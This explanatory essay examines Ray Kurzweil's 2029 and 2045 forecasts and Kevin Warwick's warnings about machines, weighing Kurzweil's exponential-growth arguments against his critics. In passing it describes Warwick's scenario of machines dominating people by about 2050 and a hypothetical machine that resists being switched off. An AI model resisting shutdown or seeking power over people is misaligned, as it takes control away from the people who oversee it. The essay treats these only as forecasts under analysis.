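# Ray Kurzweil, Kevin Warwick and the Prediction of Thinking Machines

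## Who are Kurzweil and Warwick, and what did they mean by a thinking machine?

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and author. Kevin Warwick is a British engineer who was for many years a professor of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Since the 1990s both men have told a wide public that machines as intelligent as people are near. Both are futurists, people who make a public career of forecasting technology and its effects, but they built machines before they wrote about the future of machines. Kurzweil expects human-level machine intelligence by 2029 and looks forward to it. Warwick warned in 1997 that machines could dominate people by about 2050. The two men had rather different things in mind, though their forecasts sound similar.

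### Ray Kurzweil

Kurzweil, born in Queens, New York, in 1948, built a simple computing device at twelve and at fifteen began his first project in pattern recognition, which means getting machines to find regularities in data. In high school he wrote to Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and he chose to study there partly because of Minsky. He made his name with the Kurzweil Reading Machine for blind people, released in 1976. According to Lemelson-MIT's *Raymond Kurzweil*, a flatbed scanner took in print one line at a time, software identified each character in any typeface, a set of rules converted spelling into pronunciation, and a speech synthesizer spoke the words aloud. The whole system ran in 64 kilobytes of memory. Lemelson-MIT also repeats the claim that this was the first commercial product to use AI successfully, which deserves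 some caution because the programme gave Kurzweil its $500,000 prize in 2001.

The musician Stevie Wonder, one of the machine's first users, suggested that Kurzweil try to close the gap between acoustic and electronic instruments. The result was the K250 of 1983, a keyboard synthesizer that could reproduce the sound of a grand piano. By then Kurzweil had also worked on speech recognition and begun to chart how fast information technology was improving.

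Kurzweil's first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), combined his survey of AI with essays by researchers and philosophers, including Minsky. He first made his forecast for 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he also predicted that human and machine intelligence would merge in 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

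Google hired Kurzweil in 2012. The publisher's description of his memoir *My Exponential Life* (2027), due next July, lists his posts there as director of engineering and later "principal researcher and AI visionary", and refers to his thirteen years at the company in the past tense. But he may still work there. In September 2026 Subsense (2026), a California company that develops brain-computer links, announced him as an adviser and described him as still at Google, as did the journalist Oreskovic (2026) in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*.

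### Kevin Warwick

Warwick, born in Coventry in 1954, left school at sixteen for an apprenticeship with British Telecom. He took his first degree at 22, then a doctorate at Imperial College London, and was 33 when the University of Reading offered him its chair in cybernetics, according to the lecture-site profile *Kevin Warwick*. He became famous for other things, but much of his early research concerned self-tuning controllers, which adjust their own settings as the process they control changes.

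In the best-known example, one of Warwick's small robots at Reading, controlled by an artificial neural network, learned to move around without bumping into things and then sent what it had learned to another robot in Buffalo, New York, over the internet. The University of Illinois Press exaggerates such abilities when it advertises the paperback of Warwick's *March of the Machines* (2004) with a promise of robots that "behave as they wish with regard to human beings".

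Warwick also experimented on himself. In 1998 he had a radio transmitter put under his skin, and doors and lights in his building responded as he came near. In 2002 surgeons in Oxford connected an array of 100 electrodes to a nerve in his left wrist, and from New York he used the signals to move a robot arm in Reading. He tells that story in *I, Cyborg*. The Register, a technology news site, nicknamed him "Captain Cyborg". Museum of the Moving Image's *Kevin Warwick* credits him with more than 600 research papers and 27 books written or edited, only three of them for general readers. The most relevant book here is *March of the Machines*, first published in 1997. He moved to Coventry University in 2014 and is now an emeritus professor there.

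### The terms

In the *Turing test*, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses by text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The judge sees only the replies, so the test measures only behaviour. An organiser has to choose how long the conversations last, who judges them and how many judges a machine must fool, and a program that passes under one set of rules may fail badly under another.

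*Human-level AI*, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can. Writers define it differently, and the choice of definition moves the forecast date by decades. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many fields. They cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for machines having taken over all human labour. Part of that 69-year gap comes from the time companies need to put a capability to use. But Sarma and colleagues also report that changing the wording of a question, with the definition held fixed, can shift the answer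 by ten to fifteen years.

*Moore's law* is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, class it as a non-causal model, one that extends a past trend without an account of what drives it. They think this one has worked very well, as such models can, but they worry that a forecaster who relies on one has little basis for saying why the trend should continue.

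A quantity that doubles at regular intervals grows *exponentially*. Starting from 1 and doubling every two years, it reaches:

- 32 after ten years (5 doublings)
- 1,024 after twenty years (10 doublings)
- 32,768 after thirty years (15 doublings)

Adding 1 every two years instead would give 6, 11 and 16. On the doubling curve, half of the final total is added in the last two years of the thirty. Someone who trusts the curve can therefore expect a machine far short of human ability to reach it soon, a forecast that will seem absurd to anyone judging by the progress of the past few years.

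Kurzweil relies on a broader claim than Moore's law. His *law of accelerating returns* holds that technologies, above all information technologies, improve exponentially because each advance speeds the next. He calls the end point of this process the *singularity*, the time when machine intelligence merged with human intelligence changes life beyond prediction. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had already popularised the word in a 1993 essay, but the date of 2045 is Kurzweil's. In a Guardian interview reported in Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, he said that people will by then have multiplied their intelligence a million times. A millionfold increase is twenty doublings, which would take forty years at the pace of Moore's law. Kurzweil, speaking around the time of his 2024 book, allowed about half as long. This calculation gives only a sense of the scale of what he expects,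 because intelligence can't be measured by counting transistors.

### Four things "machines will soon think" can mean

Someone who predicts a thinking machine may mean that it will converse like a person, do any intellectual work, be conscious, or have power over people. One of these predictions could come true without the others. For example, a program might chat convincingly but be useless for accounting, and an automated weapon could have a great deal of power over people without being able to hold a conversation.

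Kurzweil predicted the first of these, conversation, for 2029, with the Turing test as his measure. According to Cambridge Blog's *Kevin Warwick*, Warwick judged Turing tests in 2001 and 2006, helped to organise them in 2008, 2012 and 2014, and in 2012 also served as a hidden human, one of the people the judges had to tell apart from the programs. After the 2014 event he announced that a program had passed. His warning about machine power, though, never depended on machines being able to converse.

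Kurzweil is again definite about intellectual work, which he largely treats together with conversation. He thinks a machine could survive a long and searching Turing test only if it understood roughly as much as a person does, so he gives one date for both. Whether he is right about this is one of the main questions in judging him, because a much weaker machine could pass a looser test. Warwick also expected machines to become more intelligent than people, but he objected to making human thought the standard. *Slaves of the machines* (2000), a review of his book *QI* in Times Higher Education, describes him as a scientist who believes that computers already are more intelligent than people. No computer in 2000 met Kurzweil's standard, so the claim makes sense only if intelligence includes things like speed and memory, where computers had been ahead for decades.

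Kurzweil is most careful when he writes about consciousness. He predicted in 1999 that by 2029 machines would claim to be conscious and that most people would accept the claim. This is a forecast about human opinion, which a survey could check. He does not think any objective test could settle whether the machines were right. The publisher's blurb for his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* is bolder, offering a world "where the soul and the silicon chip unite". Warwick's warning does not depend on consciousness, because a machine that resists being switched off is dangerous whether or not it feels anything.

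In his 1997 hardback, *March of the Machines: Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World*, Warwick argued that once machines are more intelligent than people, commercial and military pressure will make their takeover all but inevitable. Kurzweil instead expects people to join with the machines, which would leave no separate group to rule over them. In his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, as quoted in Publishers Weekly, he writes that people will build brain–computer interfaces that "vastly expand our neocortices with layers of virtual neurons".

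Warwick also thinks people will have to enhance themselves with technology to keep machines from overtaking them, and he has said of himself, "There is no way I want to stay a mere human." He wants the upgrade as a defence, while Kurzweil wants it because he thinks a larger mind is a good thing to have. They have also differed over the method. In 2003, the year after Warwick's operation, Kurzweil testified that nanobots, robots small enough to travel through the bloodstream, would be a better way to extend the brain than surgical implants. The company Kurzweil now advises is pursuing a similar idea, using charged nanoparticles that enter the brain through the nose and respond to magnetic coils in a headset. Oreskovic reports that the work is still preclinical, with some experiments on mice.

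### The dated claims

People have predicted thinking machines since the early days of computing. Turing expected machines to reach a 30% pass rate on his test by 2000, and Armstrong and colleagues found that later forecasts ranged from "impossible" to "just around the corner". AI researchers have made many such predictions, and many of those failed.

Armstrong and colleagues distinguish *timelines*, which give the date of a milestone, from *scenarios*, which state what will follow if some condition holds. Kurzweil mostly deals in timelines. Warwick's claim is essentially a scenario in which people will lose control of machines if machines become more intelligent than they are. He attaches a date to it, but the scenario could hold even if the date is wrong. Some dates are also easier to check than others. An agreed version of the Turing test would settle most of what Kurzweil says about 2029.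 It is much less clear what observation in 2045 would show that the singularity had not arrived.

| Who | When he made the claim | Date given | What he said would happen | Sense of "thinking machine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 1999, kept in 2005 and 2024 | 2029 | Machines reach human-level intelligence and pass the Turing test | Conversation and any intellectual work |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | 2029 | Machines claim to be conscious and most people accept it | Consciousness, as a matter of public opinion |
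| Kurzweil | 2024 | 2030s | Nanobots and brain–computer interfaces add artificial parts to human thinking | Merger of people and machines |
| Kurzweil | 2005, kept in 2024 | 2045 | The singularity | Merger of people and machines |
| Warwick | 1997 | About 2050 | Machines more intelligent than people could dominate them | Power over people |
| Warwick | 2014 | 2014 | A program has passed the Turing test | Conversation |

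## How does Kurzweil arrive at the date 2029?

Kurzweil arrives at 2029 by adding two estimates. In his 1999 book he predicted that by 2019, $1,000 would buy as many calculations per second as a human brain performs. He then allowed about another decade for people to work out the software. The first estimate mostly extrapolates a historical trend, so anyone can check it, but the second is much more of a judgement because it rests on his expectations for brain research.

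He first studied such trends to work out when to launch his own products. In Edge's *The Singularity* he explains that most inventors fail because the market isn't ready for their invention, not because they can't get it to work. He later applied the same method to the distant future.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law, as he stated it in 1999, is that the time between important events in an evolutionary process grows shorter as order increases exponentially. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, so he applies the same law to the first cells, the first tools and the first computers.

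His essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) explains the mechanism more plainly. People use each stage of technology to make the next, as when engineers design a new chip on computers that contain the old one. As computing gets cheaper, people also spend more on it, which pays for more research. The first feedback makes progress exponential, and the second increases the rate of exponential growth.

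An appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), puts this into equations. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

- V = c₁W
- dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, and the solution is ordinary exponential growth, W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). He then adds total spending on computers, N, and assumes that it grows exponentially as well, N = c₃e^(c₄t). The rate of learning becomes c₂NV, and the solution is now a *double exponential*, in which the exponent grows exponentially:

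W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t)]

A lot depends on the second assumption, which means that doubling the available computing power doubles the rate of discovery, however much people already know. If discoveries instead get harder to make, so that the rate rises only with the square root of computing power, knowledge grows roughly as the square of time, which is far slower than any exponential. If the rate rises with the square of computing power, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil considers this last case but rejects it because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. The appendix has no case in which discoveries get harder. He calls his assumption conservative, arguing that separate innovations multiply each other's effects. That may be true of some innovations, but the equations can't establish it, so the argument needs historical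 data.

### A century of computers

Kurzweil's data come from a chart in his 1999 book that plots 49 calculators and computers from 1900 to 1998 by their *price-performance*, the amount of computation per second that a fixed sum of money buys. He used $1,000, adjusted for inflation. Five of the machines were mechanical, three used electrical relays, eleven used vacuum tubes, twelve used separate transistors and eighteen used integrated circuits.

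Kurzweil drew the chart on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same factor, so steady exponential growth makes a straight line. The points lay close to a curve that bent slightly upwards. In the 2001 essay he gave the doubling time as three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by the time he was writing. He also wrote in Scientific American that it had taken ninety years to build the first $1,000 computer that could execute a million instructions per second, and that $1,000 computers were now gaining another million instructions per second every day.

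Two conclusions follow, if the chart is sound. One is that Moore's law is only the latest part of a longer trend. Kurzweil calls integrated circuits the fifth *paradigm*, or basic method, of computing, and expected their shrinking to stop by 2019. Three-dimensional circuits would then take over, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes. The other is that the doubling time should continue to fall. He fitted this formula to the twentieth-century data, where S is calculations per second for $1,000:

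S = 10^[6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00]

Kurzweil's formula gives a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second for 1900, about 2.5 billion for 2000, and about 10¹⁶ for 2023. The implied doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to fourteen months in 2000 and eleven months in 2023.

From 2000 onwards, Kurzweil's projection also switches from counting ordinary computer instructions to counting the simple calculations that a neural network performs at its connections, which he reckoned were at least 100 times cheaper. By his own conversion, counting ordinary instructions throughout would make his hardware date about six years later.

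### The brain's computing capacity

To find out where the curve crosses the human brain, Kurzweil needs a figure for the brain in the same units. In the 2001 essay he multiplies three numbers:

- 100 billion neurons (10¹¹)
- 1,000 connections per neuron (10³)
- 200 calculations per second at each connection (2 × 10²)

The product is 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Kurzweil had used the same three numbers in a 1992 magazine column, *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*. In the 2001 essay he called his estimates "conservatively high", though he noted that there were higher and lower ones.

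In his 2005 book, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power in another way, by scaling up from the computation needed to do the job of one part. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that reproducing the retina's image processing would take about 1,000 million instructions per second. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retinal tissue that does this work, so it would need about 10¹⁴. Lloyd Watts's software for locating sounds needed about 10¹¹ calculations per second to match a region with at least a thousandth of the brain's neurons, which also gives about 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum needed 10⁸, which scales up to 10¹⁵. Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ to be safe.

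These estimates are all for *functional simulation*, which means reproducing what a brain region does without copying how each cell does it. He allowed 10¹⁹ for a model of the individual neurons, including the complicated interactions in their branches. Moravec's and Watts's figures agree quite well, but both come from the early processing of sights and sounds. Extending them to the whole brain assumes that memory and reasoning need about as much computation per gram or per neuron as hearing does.

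Dettmers (2015), a machine-learning researcher, thinks such estimates are far too low. He points out that neurons can learn even when they do not fire, because proteins and local electric potentials inside them process information, and that neurons also adjust which proteins they make. Each of these processes could add several powers of ten to the total if a machine had to reproduce it. Kurzweil had already answered a similar criticism in 2005, in a reply reprinted in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*. He accepts that real connections are far more complex than those in simple neural networks. But he says working models of several dozen brain regions already capture this complexity, and a region's processing is often simpler than its neurons.

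Kurzweil also argues that the exact figure hardly matters. In the 2005 book he calculated that the singularity would come about eight years later if his estimate for the brain were a thousand times too low, fifteen years later if it were a million times too low, and twenty-one years later if it were a billion times too low. These delays are short because he expects price-performance to be doubling in well under a year by then. If it doubled steadily every two years, a thousandfold error would mean a delay of twenty years and a billionfold error sixty. He can therefore dismiss doubts about the brain estimate only if his forecast of accelerating growth is right.

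### From a brain's worth of hardware to 2029

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil calls hardware with the brain's raw speed necessary but not sufficient for a machine to think. In 2005 he wrote that the software would take about a decade longer than the hardware. He expected the hardware to be available for $1,000 by around 2020, so the software would follow by around 2030.

The gap also leaves a margin for error. Kurzweil expected $1,000 of computing in 2030 to match about a thousand human brains. That is a thousand times 10¹⁶, or 10¹⁹, his figure for simulating every neuron, so even this more demanding way of imitating a brain would be affordable by then. A researcher in 2029 who used the simpler method could waste most of the machine's power on inefficient software and still have enough.

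In a recent talk quoted in the collection *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil says that in 1999 he used the price-performance data to predict human-level machine intelligence by 2029. His account leaves out his judgement about software. The data gave him a date of about 2019 for the hardware, and he added ten years for the software.

### A worked example

If $1,000 bought a billion calculations per second (10⁹) at the start of 1999, the brain figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ was 20 million times larger, a gap of just over 24 doublings. At one doubling a year, $1,000 of computing would match the brain figure in 2023. To match it in 2019, as Kurzweil predicted, the computing power that $1,000 buys would have to double about every ten months.

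The table gives the year of crossing for four doubling times, and shows how that year changes if the brain estimate is ten times too high or too low.

| Doubling time | Brain = 2 × 10¹⁵ | Brain = 2 × 10¹⁶ | Brain = 2 × 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 2016 | 2019 | 2021 |
| 12 months | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 |
| 18 months | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
| 24 months | 2040 | 2047 | 2054 |

A factor of ten is only 3.3 doublings, so a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by about three years if computing power doubles every 12 months, and by nearly seven if it doubles every 24. The doubling time matters far more, since changing it from 12 to 24 months moves the date by 24 years. Both figures were in use when Kurzweil was writing, because people applied "Moore's law" loosely to the number of transistors, the speed of a chip and the computing power a given sum could buy.

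In his 1992 column, Kurzweil wrote that under Moore's law both the number of computing elements and the speed of each one double every 18 months, so a neural computer should become four times as powerful in that time. He started from the Ricoh RN100, a specialised machine that could process 128 million connections a second, and concluded that a personal neural computer would match the brain's speed in 2012 and its memory in 2019. If power doubled only once every 18 months, the same calculation would give about 2033 for matching the brain's speed.

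### What $1,000 has bought

Graphics cards allow a rough check, since they do the parallel arithmetic that neural networks need. Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti started at $999 in late 2018, and its RTX 5080 launched at the same price in January 2025. The table compares Nvidia's peak figures for the two cards with Kurzweil's 2001 formula, in calculations per second.

| | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula for $1,000 | 5.5 × 10¹⁴ | 5.0 × 10¹⁶ |
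| $999 card, 32-bit arithmetic | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 5.6 × 10¹³ |
| $999 card, 4-bit arithmetic | 4.3 × 10¹⁴ | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ |

The 32-bit row is ordinary computer arithmetic. The 4-bit row uses numbers with only sixteen possible values, which are good enough for some neural networks and probably closer to the simple calculations Kurzweil had in mind. On that generous count, his formula was nearly right for 2019. By 2025 it was about 55 times too high, or almost 900 times in 32-bit arithmetic. The comparison still makes the cards look better than they are, because it leaves out the rest of the computer and six years of inflation.

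Neither card reaches 2 × 10¹⁶, the brain estimate Kurzweil used when he set the dates, so by that estimate $1,000 did not buy a brain's worth of computing in 2019 or 2025. If 10¹⁴ is enough, as the retina and hearing calculations suggest, the 2019 card already reached it in 4-bit arithmetic. The choice of brain estimate matters quite a lot once growth slows down.

Kurzweil prefers to look at the whole period, and in the same recent talk he says that a dollar buys 75 quadrillion times as much computation on a current Nvidia chip as it did on a machine built in 1939. That is about 56 doublings in some 85 years, or one every 18 months. Under his 2001 schedule, about 12 of them came before 1966, which leaves 44 since then, or one every 16 months on average. By his own figures, then, computing has improved enormously but hasn't kept up the yearly doubling he reported in 2001, let alone a faster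 one.

A shortfall in the computing power that $1,000 buys damages the 2029 forecast less than it may seem to, because a company building an AI system can spend many millions of times as much. The $1,000 price served to make the forecast vivid. The shortfall delays the day when everyone can own a thinking machine, but it has little bearing on when someone will first build one.

### Objections to the curve

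Armstrong and colleagues asked whether Kurzweil's general law would still have held if history had gone a little differently. They devised this test, which they call a counterfactual resiliency check, for non-causal models such as Moore's law. If a small accident could have broken a pattern, then either the pattern is not a law or the usual account of history is wrong. Kurzweil's law does badly on this test. A meteor impact or a nearby gamma-ray burst could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years. The ancient Greeks might have started a small industrial revolution, or a worse Black Death might have ruined Europe before the Renaissance. Accepting that a law fixed the pace of these events would mean rejecting much of what biologists and historians believe, and Kurzweil is not an expert in their fields. Armstrong and colleagues found no evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who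 endorsed the law. They conclude that it is "almost certainly in error" and works best as a literary device.

They are much less critical of the version that covers only computing. It is hard to think of a plausible history of the past fifty years in which technological civilisation survived but computers did not improve exponentially. The trend has also continued through several changes of hardware. They suggest that the trend may need a free market, in which case the test has uncovered a hidden assumption.

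Kurzweil's writings contain a partial reply. He says that the computing trend continued through war and peace, and in the 2005 appendix he treats even the Great Depression as a small cycle on top of exponential growth, after which the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been. This answers the objection for computers and perhaps for the economy, but not for the meteor, because evolution need not make up for lost time. But the 2029 forecast needs only the computing trend, so Kurzweil could give up the general law and lose very little of his argument for that date.

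The programmer Dan Luu is harsher about computing itself, accusing Kurzweil of picking data that suit his theory and then rounding up. A fitted curve with several bends will shoot upwards after the last data point if the early points are low enough. Luu describes the curve as a cubic through several points for silicon chips and one much older point. This doesn't match the chart in the 1999 book, where 31 of the 49 machines had no integrated circuits and the curve was a fourth-order polynomial, which can bend once more than a cubic. His worry about the bend is still a good one. A straight line between the values that Kurzweil's formula gives for 1900 and 2000 has a doubling time of 25 months and reaches the brain figure in about 2048. The curve bends upwards and reaches it in 2023, about 25 years earlier.

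Kurzweil partly anticipated this. In the 1999 book he admitted that the bend might come from two separate trends acting together, and he offered a more cautious reading with only one level of exponential growth. That reading still fits his claim that exponential growth began long before Moore's law, but it makes his prediction that $1,000 will buy the computing power of a human brain in 2019 hard to justify.

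Luu also complains that Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve and ignored the engineering. Chip makers around 2000 were racing to beat an official industry roadmap, which made progress look faster than exponential for a while. Engineers knew this could not last. They expected an end to Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors can run faster without the chip getting hotter, and expected wire delays to limit speed soon. Luu recalls that undergraduate courses covered all this at the time.

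The physicist Theodore Modis, who makes forecasts from growth curves, has argued that Kurzweil mistakes the first part of an S-curve for an exponential. An S-curve rises slowly, then quickly, and levels off as it nears a ceiling. On the logistic curve, the simplest S-curve, a quantity that has reached a tenth of its ceiling is only 10% below the exponential it has been following. A 10% gap is invisible on a chart that covers more than ten powers of ten. Yet at that point the exponential would reach the ceiling in only three or four more doublings, so the data can look exponential until shortly before growth slows.

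Kurzweil agrees that growth in individual technologies levels off, including the growth described by Moore's law. He argues that a new S-curve follows each old one, as has happened four times in computing, from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He says that technology draws on knowledge and ingenuity, unlike rabbits in Australia, which run out of food, and he does not expect computing to approach the physical limits of matter and energy in this century. Luu quotes a similar point Kurzweil made in 1990, that chips use "insignificant amounts of electricity", and replies that resources have not become irrelevant so far.

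Four successful transitions between computing technologies are evidence that a fifth could happen, but the argument doesn't show that it will happen on time. A ten-year pause between two technologies would barely show on a chart of the whole century, but it would make a forecast for 2029 wrong. The sixth paradigm did not arrive as Kurzweil described it. Instead, graphics processors and other highly parallel chips, still made mainly from silicon, took over much of the computing.

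### Which dates have moved

Kurzweil has kept to 2029 for 27 years. In *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, O'Keefe (2013) asked him how long it would take to build a working artificial brain, and he answered, "On that question I've consistently said 2029." At a 2019 conference, according to COSM, he gave the same year for computers to pass the Turing test and acquire common sense.

Kurzweil's hardware date has been less steady. It was 2012 in the 1992 column and 2019 in the 1999 book. The 2001 essay gives about 2020 in one place and about 2023 in another, and the 2005 book gives 2020, 2023 and 2025, depending partly on whether the machine uses specialised chips or idle computers over the internet. The 2029 date has not moved with these, so it is not simply the hardware date plus ten years. Instead, the time allowed for software has shrunk, to as little as four years when the hardware arrives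 in 2025.

Kurzweil has also kept 2045 as the date of the singularity. That date comes from a separate calculation in his 2005 book. He assumed that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. That is a billion lots of $1,000, so each year's new computers would add 10²⁶ calculations per second, equal to ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each. By the mid-2040s, he projected, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a year's new computers would have a billion times the capacity of humanity. That billionfold gain requires thirty doublings in about fifteen years, or one every six months. However, the book's appendix puts 10²⁶ for $1,000 at around 2049, four years after his date for the singularity.

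AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs this argument and finds it odd that Kurzweil requires a factor of a billion for the singularity, since new machines that matched all human brains in the early 2030s would surely be disruptive enough. It also notes that he compares the computers built in a single year with all living brains, when he should compare all the computers in use. This is a minor fault, since computers don't last very long. The choice of a billion is a bigger problem, because a different multiple would have produced a different year. His prediction for 2045 has also varied. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by then, but in his interview around the time of the 2024 book the figure was a millionfold.

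Kurzweil has postponed his forecast for life extension. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would be adding more than a year, so a person's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking with age. Luu found that life expectancy was actually rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that by 2016, 15 years after the original forecast, Kurzweil had postponed the date by 18 years, to 2029.

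Kurzweil gave the latest version of this prediction in a San Francisco talk on 7 April 2026, which Cha reported for a Korean newspaper in *커즈와일 “2032년 이후 노화 사망 사라질 것”*. He now expects that by 2032 people will get back a full year of life for every year they live. He said they currently get back about four months, less than the "almost a half a year" he claimed in 2001. The predicted date has slipped only three years since 2016, though, so it is no longer receding by a year for every year that passes.

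He did not move the other date. AGI, he told the same audience, will certainly arrive by 2029 at the latest.

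## Why would enough computing power produce a mind?

Kurzweil argues that a computer, however fast, needs the right software to think, and he allowed a decade for people to work out what that software should be. He expected them to learn mainly from the brain. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1999, he complained that the philosopher John Searle had reviewed his book without discussing its "primary thesis", that people are learning to organise computing power "by reverse engineering the human brain itself".

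### Where the software was to come from

*Brain reverse engineering* means working out how the brain computes in enough detail to build software on the same principles. Kurzweil expected researchers to scan one brain region at a time, work out what it does to the signals that reach it, write a program that does the same, and compare the results. He also expected scanners to improve exponentially, as computers had. Early products of this kind of research included the models of hearing and of the cerebellum from which he estimated the brain's computing capacity, and the Mobileye system, which warns drivers of collisions. According to Kurzweil (2013), in *How to Make a Mind*, Mobileye draws partly on a model of the brain's visual processing by Tomaso Poggio of MIT.

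Kurzweil also hopes that people will scan individual brains and run the copies on computers, which is usually called *uploading*. This is much harder than building an intelligent machine, because each copy has to include that person's memories and habits. Someone who only wants an intelligent machine can ignore such details and look for the general method.

Kurzweil expected much of the software to learn, so programmers would not have to write all of it by hand. An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and a training procedure adjusts the strength of those connections when the network gets an example wrong. An evolutionary algorithm makes many random variants of a solution, keeps the best ones, combines and alters them, and repeats this for many generations.

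In the 1999 book, Kurzweil treated methods like these as parts of a set of formulas for intelligence that people had begun to discover. Searle's review, also in The New York Review of Books, quotes his reasoning about how long the rest would take. Kurzweil argued that evolution needed a few billion years, that people had "made a good start in a few thousand years", and that they would probably finish "in a few more decades". This is much looser than his treatment of hardware, for which he charted the price of computing across 49 machines. He had no similar chart of how many of the formulas people had found.

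Kurzweil made his case to AI researchers in July 2006, in a talk on why a machine would be able to pass the Turing test within 25 years. Chao and Aggarwal (2006) report in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium* that he admitted children could still do things that machines couldn't, citing Minsky's example that nobody could tell a machine how to tie shoelaces. But he also pointed to the enormous collections of data on the internet. Researchers had once struggled to collect enough images to train a program, and now they could find them easily.

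### The neocortex as a hierarchy of patterns

By 2012 Kurzweil had a more definite theory of what to copy. In *How to Create a Mind*, he argues that the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, contains about 300 million pattern recognisers, all built in much the same way. They form a hierarchy in which some respond to the strokes of a printed letter, others to whole letters, others to words, and so on up to abstract ideas. Signals also travel down the hierarchy, so after the letters A, P, P and L, the recogniser for "apple" makes the one for E easier to trigger.

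If Kurzweil is right, reverse engineering the neocortex is a much smaller job than it looks, because researchers need to understand only one kind of circuit and the rules for connecting its copies. They could then build as many copies as they like. Kurzweil points out that a skull has room for only 300 million, while a data centre could hold billions or trillions.

An artificial neocortex would still have to be taught. Kurzweil proposed to start with networks that could already recognise speech, printed characters and the structure of language, and then have the system read the web. He thought it could learn only roughly one level of ideas at a time, so it would have to read the same documents repeatedly, getting more out of them each time. He would add a module that constantly searched for contradictions among the system's ideas, and another that looked for solutions to open questions in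 unrelated fields. The system would also have something like Wolfram|Alpha, an online service that computes answers from checked data, for exact calculation. Once one system had learned a skill, it could pass the skill to others in minutes or even seconds.

The philosopher Colin McGinn attacked the book in a review in March 2013. A letter to The New York Review of Books in reply sided with him, arguing that the book made the classic mistake of confusing analogues with homologues. Analogues do the same job, as the wings of birds and insects do, while homologues share an origin. Computers and brains may both recognise patterns, according to the letter, but they do it differently. This is a serious problem for a theory of the brain but a much smaller one for a plan to build AI, since a program that recognises patterns well is useful even if the neocortex works in some other way.

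### Does the brain get harder to understand?

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and later set up an institute for brain science, criticised Kurzweil's schedule in an October 2011 article with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. They argued that a computer chip has billions of identical transistors in regular rows, while evolution has shaped each structure in the brain for a particular job. The closer scientists look, the more variation they find, so understanding the brain "is getting harder as we learn more". Allen and Greaves called this problem the complexity brake. The economist Arnold Kling reprints the article's central passage in his blog post *The Complexity Brake* and thinks that cancer and macroeconomics also get harder to understand as we learn more about them.

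AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out the full argument, which has roughly these steps:

1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. People could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, by duplicating a brain, or by designing something equivalent from scratch.
3. They will not understand the brain well enough by 2045, because discoveries come irregularly and each one reveals further complexity.
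4. They will not duplicate a brain by then either, because a scan is not enough without knowledge of how the parts behave.
5. They will not design an equivalent from scratch by then, because AI research is a long way off and is not speeding up.

On the last step, Allen and Greaves pointed out that AI programs were narrow. A program that played excellent chess could not apply its skill to other games. The best medical diagnosis programs contained extensive knowledge about the body but could not work out that a tightrope walker must have a good sense of balance.

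If every step of Allen and Greaves's argument is sound, there will be no human-level AI before 2045, let alone by 2029. But the argument works only if all the routes to human-level AI are slow, and AI Impacts found too little in the article to judge whether they are. Allen and Greaves gave no measure of how fast brain science or AI was advancing, or of how far it had to go. Without those numbers, saying that progress is slow and much remains to be done doesn't rule out human-level AI by a particular year.

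Within days, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book whose title he was mocking, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay. Kurzweil gave a more substantial answer in the 2012 book. He estimated that the genetic information from which a brain develops comes to only about 25 million bytes. Most of the brain's complexity must therefore arise as it grows, he argued, and much of the result is the same circuit repeated with variations.

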